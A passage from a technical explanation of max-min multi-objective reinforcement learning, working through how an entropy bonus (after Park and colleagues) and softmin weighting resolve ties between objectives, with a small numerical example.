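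### Smoothing the policy instead of the weights

An earlier method, from *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), kept the hard minimum and smoothed the policy instead. It relied on the fact that max-min training is equivalent to finding the weights, summing to one, that minimize the best attainable weighted reward. This problem is convex, but the weights that solve it may not determine the policy.

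Their example has one state, two objectives and three actions, with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The max-min policy picks each of the first two actions half the time and averages 1.5 per step on each objective. With the optimal weights of 1/2 and 1/2, the first two actions each have a weighted reward of 1.5, and the third has a weighted reward of 1. As with the frozen weights in the two-group example, an ordinary algorithm can then pick the first action every time, which gives the second objective zero reward.

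Park and colleagues add a bonus for the policy's entropy, which is the same as a KL penalty towards a uniform reference policy. Writing β for its coefficient, the first two actions each get probability

$$\frac{1}{2+\exp(-1/(2\beta))}.$$

At β = 0.1 this is 0.498, and each objective earns 1.498. At β = 1 it is 0.384, and each earns 1.38. With the bonus, the weights determine a unique policy, but the inferior third action gets some probability. In the paper's experiments, its algorithm outperformed existing methods at raising the lowest return.

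Entropy doesn't remove the corner, however. In the two-group example with a uniform reference and β = 0.1, the hard max-min optimum stays at p = 0.222, where both groups have utility 0.433. The weights that support it are 0.194 and 0.806, but they can't be computed from two equal utilities and have to come from the separate search over weights. An algorithm that follows whichever group is currently worse off would still switch back and forth. Softmin makes the weights a definite function of the utilities, but without a penalty on the policy, freezing those weights still leaves ties between responses. A training run therefore needs both τ and β above zero to compute the weights from the utilities and avoid these ties.
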